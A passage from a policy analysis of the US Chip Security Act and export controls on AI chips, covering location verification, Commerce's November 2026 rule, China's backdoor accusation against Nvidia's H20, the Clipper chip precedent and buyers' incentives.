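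Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Nvidia already had signing keys in its chips and software to use them, while another member of the association might have had to develop both. Trade associations also tend to speak for their least prepared members. The mandate might even help Nvidia if it could comply more cheaply than its rivals.

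"Potentially infeasible" is also a poor description of the bill as amended. Companies have long counted their equipment and admitted auditors, and either practice could satisfy the act if Commerce agreed. The objection is more reasonable for location checks across hundreds of thousands of chips, because nobody has published error rates at that scale. Foster's account does not fill this gap, since an engineer can be right that a check is possible without knowing how often it will wrongly flag a lawful chip.

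The June text would reduce the harm from such errors by allowing companies reasonable time to verify or repair a mechanism before they report it. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 chips fail a check, and 99 percent of the failures are network faults that clear up within the time allowed. The company would have to report only the other ten chips. A longer period would protect honest operators better, but it would also give smugglers more time to move chips or invent an explanation.

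Commerce could also waive the act's requirements, but only if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt adequately with competition from foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. A chip maker's complaint that customers disliked the software would probably not justify a waiver.

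### The security objection

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that the act could create new weaknesses in the chips it is meant to protect. Location software has to communicate with something outside the data center, which gives attackers another program to search for flaws. A flaw in one company's software could affect every customer that installed it. The risk is serious for banks and governments, which may have kept their most sensitive machines offline to avoid such exposure.

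Huizenga's text would require Commerce to consider whether stronger mechanisms could introduce vulnerabilities and to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. These instructions are useful, but they apply to the later enhancements, not the first year's mechanisms. The general protection also became slightly weaker between drafts. In July 2025, the act did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and by June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine." Almost any added software creates some risk, so the bill probably needed this change to allow location software at all.

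On-site audits avoid the problem because they need no new code on the chip, but they create a different security risk by letting outsiders into the building. A data center that handles military work might prefer an inspector's visit to a permanent connection, while a commercial cloud company with 50 sites would probably prefer the software. Letting Commerce vary the mechanism helps here, though it makes the law less predictable.

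The act would also let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it would help enforcement now and could help verify an international treaty later. But the record would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services, so Commerce would need to protect it at least as carefully as the chips.

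### Into the defense bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach other bills to it. In July 2026 they moved to attach the Chip Security Act and two other measures aimed at China to the NDAA. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

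The defense bill was unusually contentious that summer for reasons unrelated to chips. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version a week earlier. President Trump also said he would not sign any other legislation until Congress sent him a voting bill.

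Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three chip measures in the defense bill, and that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker who needed to agree. Scott first signaled support for the measures on December 3, according to Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

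As of December 4, the Chip Security Act was very likely to be in the final defense bill, but it was not yet law. The leaders had not released the package, though Bloomberg expected them to do so within days. They could still change the wording or remove the act. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

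The other two bills would change the smuggling problem that the Chip Security Act addresses. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of the machines that make advanced chips. If both worked, Chinese companies would find it harder to buy or make good chips, and smugglers could charge more. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." The June text of the Chip Security Act would not guarantee this, because the Commerce Department could rely on audits instead of tags.

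### The November rule on remote access

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule addresses both smuggling and remote rental. It sets licence requirements for five countries and places controls on foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China.

The licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand let officials examine a buyer before the chips are shipped. A shell company in Kuala Lumpur would have to explain who owned it and what it planned to do with 5,000 GPUs, though it could lie. Honest buyers would have to go through the same process.

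Location checks can't enforce the remote-access part. If a Malaysian company rented 10,000 chips in Johor to a developer in Beijing, an investigator would need the data center's customer records to discover it. The investigator would also have to find out who was behind each customer, since a Chinese developer could rent through a company registered in Singapore.

The two parts of the rule therefore need different evidence, and proof of where a data center's chips are covers only one of them. A licence could require both signed location reports for the chips and identity checks for large customers. The identity checks would be more intrusive, because a data center's customer list is commercially sensitive.

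### Verification as a condition of a licence

A licence requirement gives the government something to trade, because a promise of faster approval could make location software worth having. A buyer who expects to gain from it should accept if

d × π > c + r

where d is the number of days that verification saves, π is the buyer's daily profit from the chips, c is the cost of verification, and r is the expected loss from errors, leaks or later misuse of the software.

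Suppose a company has ordered 10,000 chips that it can rent out for $2 an hour each, and half of the revenue is profit. Each day of delay costs it $240,000. A year of verification software at $125 per chip would cost $1.25 million, which the company would recover if the software shortened the delay by a little over five days. Shortening it by 30 days would save $7.2 million, almost $6 million more than the software would cost.

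That sum might not be enough for a buyer who feared a kill switch. The chips cost $300 million at $30,000 each, so a 2 percent chance of losing them all would cancel the remaining gain. This is an extreme case, since a government would rarely disable a whole data center, but it shows why the wording of the kill-switch clause matters to buyers. A firm legal ban on remote shutdown could do more to persuade them than cheaper software.

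Supporters of the Chip Security Act have made a version of this argument from the start, treating verification as what makes chip exports politically possible. According to the 2025 text, better security would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger, faster shipments to more countries. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that if the United States was going to export advanced chips, it needed confidence that the Chinese military would not get them.

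The promise became vaguer as the bill progressed. The July 2025 redraft suggested faster licence processing for chips with enhanced mechanisms. The June 2026 text only requires Commerce to "develop incentives" and to send Congress any recommendations it has for relaxing controls on protected chips. Commerce could require the software in the first year and never offer anything in return. Because the act would apply to all covered exports, compliance alone also wouldn't earn buyers better treatment than their competitors.

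No current Commerce rule appears to offer easier licensing expressly in return for location verification. The closest is the January 2026 rule on chips for China, which allows case-by-case review of Nvidia's H200 and similar models if applicants meet certain security and supply requirements, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A buyer in Malaysia who installs Fleet Intelligence can still only hope that officials will view the application more favorably.

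Commerce could turn that hope into a rule by promising a decision within, say, 30 days to buyers who agree to verification. The offer would also help officials tell buyers apart, because revealing where the chips are would do an honest company little harm but would end a smuggler's business. It would work best with companies that expect to order again. A shell company planning a single shipment could agree to verification, receive its chips and never switch them on in Malaysia, so officials would still need to investigate new buyers before their first delivery or hold a large deposit until they had verified that the chips were in the right place.

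## China's backdoor accusation against Nvidia's H20

Faster export approval may not win over buyers who suspect that a chip contains undisclosed controls. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden ways around a device's security) in the H20, a less powerful AI chip that Nvidia sold in China because of US export limits. The regulator published no evidence of any, but Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from using the chip, and Nvidia sold very few. However, Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips, and fear of hidden controls was probably not their government's main reason for discouraging them.

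### What the regulator alleged

Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice from China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The notice alleged that serious security problems had been exposed in Nvidia's chips and gave two grounds: that US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already "mature." *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives only these two grounds.

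Neither is good evidence about the H20. If Nvidia's chips had already been reporting their locations to Washington, Congress would have had little reason to demand that they start. The claim attributed to experts was closer to the truth for tracking than for shutdown, since off-switches for AI chips still had no working prototype in April 2026. Even if Nvidia knew how to build these features, that wouldn't show it had built them into the H20.

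The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting material, which left the company trying to prove that there was no backdoor. Inspectors could examine the firmware on a sample of chips, but they could not check tens of billions of transistors one by one. Even a perfect inspection could not rule out a future backdoor, because Nvidia could add a shutdown function in a later signed firmware update. A data center could refuse updates, but any security flaws they fixed would then remain on its chips.

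The summons was not itself a penalty, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). A formal cybersecurity review, which Nvidia was not under when it received the summons, would have been much more serious. The regulator opened a review of the American memory chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed the company seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of dealing with it.

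Geopolitechs argued that the American location proposals were the regulator's key reason for acting. The White House had recommended exploring location verification in its AI Action Plan the week before. None of the proposals had become a requirement, so Nvidia faced scrutiny over a control that its chips did not have to include. Armatix had a similar problem in 2014, when gun owners attacked shops over a mandate that its pistol would not have triggered.

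### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia denied the accusation the same evening. In early August it published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, addressed as much to American policymakers as to Chinese ones. Nvidia argued that its chips had no kill switches and that nobody should require them.

The denial may well be true, but Nvidia offered no test results or outside audit to support it. Nvidia gave a more detailed argument against kill switches, saying that a built-in control would be a single point of failure that criminals or hostile states would try to take over. Companies and governments had rushed to fix Spectre and Meltdown, two serious flaws in computer processors, and Nvidia argued that it would make no sense to add a new weakness on purpose. It compared building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decided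 the customer shouldn't be driving.

Nvidia's concern about a single point of failure is valid, and it also applies to the signing keys behind operating licences. The rest of its argument works best against secret controls. Nvidia objected to disabling chips "without user knowledge and consent," but under the main proposals, buyers would know about the controls before they paid. They might still object, but they could factor the risk into the price they were willing to pay.

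Nvidia also rejected the comparison with phone features such as remote wipe, because those are optional software that the user controls. The distinction is right, but in November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence monitoring compulsory for foreign neoclouds. That requirement is compatible with the promise of no kill switches, but it is harder to reconcile with the idea that monitoring should be the customer's choice.

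### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's main historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while keeping a way to listen in. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the phone sent a block of data containing that call's key in a form only the government could unlock. Investigators with legal authority could collect both halves of the chip's key, unlock the block and decrypt the call. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a validity check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this check was only 16 bits long, so a random fake had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user who sent a working fake would get strong encryption that investigators could not unlock. A computer could find one in under an hour on average, which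 was too slow for most phone calls but practical for email on related hardware. Hardly anyone outside the government bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the plan within a few years.

Nvidia described the flaws as a way for "malicious parties" to tamper with the system. But Blaze's attack let users escape the government's access and did not let a stranger listen to anyone's calls, so it is a better example of owners defeating a lock meant to restrict them. The stored keys did endanger users, because a thief who got both halves could decrypt their calls, but that is separate from the problem Blaze found.

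Clipper's lack of buyers is more relevant to AI chips. A foreign company had no reason to choose a phone that American agencies could tap, and anyone with a computer could get encryption software without a government key. Clipper was more intrusive than a location check, since it exposed people's conversations rather than a machine's location. Its customers also had good alternatives, while companies that want to train large AI models have few substitutes for Nvidia's chips.

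### Sales of the H20 and H200

The US government had stopped H20 sales before China objected to them. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for exports to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it no longer expected to need. Washington granted some licences in August. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that Chinese authorities had by then spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging use of the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work.

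Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under the new licences by August 27, according to its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). It eventually sold about $60 million worth, according to the *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report. That is just over 1 percent of what it had written off in the spring.

The more powerful H200 followed a similar course. The US government licensed small quantities in February 2026, but Nvidia said in its report for the quarter ending in July that the Chinese government had restricted sales and that the company could not sell all the chips it had licences for. Sales picked up in the next quarter and then stopped. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops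 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

| Period | Chip | Nvidia's licensed sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to January 2026 | H20 | About $60 million |
| Quarter to July 26, 2026 | Mainly H200 | Less than $0.9 billion |
| Quarter to October 25, 2026 | Mainly H200 | $2.4 billion |
| After November 17, 2026 | H200 | No shipments planned |

Kress did not explain the halt. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) noted that it came a day after new US export rules and within days of Jensen Huang's departure, so it may have had little to do with Chinese demand.

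Reuters reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times all the licensed H200 sales Nvidia had reported. The figure came from two unnamed people and may be too high, or Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the chips as sold. Even a tenth of that number would be a large stockpile that China was choosing not to admit.

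### Why China bought so few

Fear of hidden controls, support for Chinese chipmakers and US export limits could each have reduced sales in a different way.

Demand for Nvidia's chips stayed strong in China, which suggests that few companies seriously feared a hidden off-switch. By late October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (close to $900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Scarcity would not have raised the price if buyers had lost interest. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card, worth over $35 billion at list price.

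The Chinese government had more reason to worry. A company can weigh the extra profit from a better chip against a small chance of losing the chip, but a government has to consider every chip in the country stopping at once, perhaps during a war. The stronger guidance against H20s in government and security work fits this concern. So does the state security ministry's warning, ten days before the summons, that people in sensitive posts could avoid foreign backdoors by using domestic chips.

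Support for domestic chipmakers better explains what Beijing did in 2026. The Information, cited by Reuters, reported that officials told leading companies in July they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted them to favor Chinese processors for running finished models. The H200 was especially useful for training, and Chinese chips could not yet match it. The policy therefore allowed American chips where they were hardest to replace and steered the rest of the market toward Chinese firms.

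A government afraid of remote shutdown might make the same distinction, because a company can resume an interrupted training run, while shutting down a live service would immediately affect millions of people. But it would be odd to let the country's best AI companies train on the H200 if officials really believed it contained a hidden control.

US export limits explain the collapse in H20 sales in the spring of 2025, three months before the accusation. They explain less of what happened after Washington granted licences that Nvidia couldn't fully use. Nvidia said it had been unable to pass on any of the 25 percent US tariff on licensed H200s, so the tariff did not deter Chinese buyers by raising the price. But American officials' remarks may have hurt sales somewhat. Two cabinet members publicly described the H20 as a fourth-rate product whose sale would hold back Huawei, China's leading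 AI chipmaker, and Geopolitechs reported that Chinese skepticism about the chip then rose sharply.

These motives also reinforce one another. China lost access to the H20 in April 2025, which gave it good reason to develop its own chips even if it was certain that the H20 had no backdoor. The accusation gave Beijing a security argument for a policy it probably wanted anyway, and may also have been useful in trade talks. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute all of the lost Chinese sales to proposals for chip controls.

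### Buyers outside China

Chinese buyers are the wrong group to look at when judging whether customers would accept location verification, because the checks are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. Customers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia and Europe would have to install the checks, but there is little evidence about whether they would accept them, and most of it is indirect.

Gulf buyers have accepted conditions in return for access. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided that both met strict security and reporting requirements. Reporting to a government is less intrusive than a lock on the chip, but these well-funded, state-backed companies evidently preferred monitored American chips to unmonitored alternatives.

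In Southeast Asia, the complaints have mainly been about lost business and delay. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes cloud providers' reaction to a reported Nvidia rule requiring them to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. One comment was, "It will definitely hurt business." The reseller with a hub in Malaysia who disliked the new export rules was willing to have his customers install Fleet Intelligence. Companies that depend on Nvidia might not criticize its software in public, so their silence about hidden controls does not prove that they trust it.

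European governments worry about relying on American technology but plan to buy more of it. The European Commission has invited bids for up to seven AI "gigafactories," each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. All of those chips are expected to come from Nvidia, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, 700,000 chips would cost $21 billion, more than half the planned €30 billion budget. The first sites are due to open by mid-2028, so they could be among the first large European projects to buy chips under the Chip Security Act, if it becomes law.

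Nvidia is in a strong commercial position. Its data center revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 117 percent from a year earlier, with almost nothing from China. It has also told customers that server prices will rise by more than 15 percent from early 2027, according to TNW. But the reported sales came before the Fleet Intelligence requirement, so they do not show that customers will accept verification.

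### When a rival becomes attractive

A buyer who distrusts American controls can't avoid them by switching to AMD, since a US law would cover AMD's exports too. The main alternative is a Chinese supplier such as Huawei, but Huawei's chips are less capable, and Chinese demand may leave few to export. A buyer in Riyadh or Jakarta would also have to consider whether Beijing could demand a backdoor in those chips.

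Suppose a buyer is choosing between an American chip with a control and a rival chip without one. The American chip is the better choice if

a > p × L

where a is the extra profit it would earn over its life, p is the chance that someone wrongly disables it, and L is the loss if they do. If the American chip would earn $20,000 more and a shutdown would cost $60,000, the buyer should accept any risk below one in three. If rivals improve until the advantage is only $3,000, the buyer should refuse any risk above 5 percent.

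This favors introducing modest controls early, while Nvidia's lead is large. Location checks are available now and add little to p, provided buyers believe they are only for reporting. Operating licences would add more. On the earlier estimates, hardened chips that could enforce them would not be widespread before 2032. By then Chinese chipmakers will have had several more years of protected sales at home to catch up.
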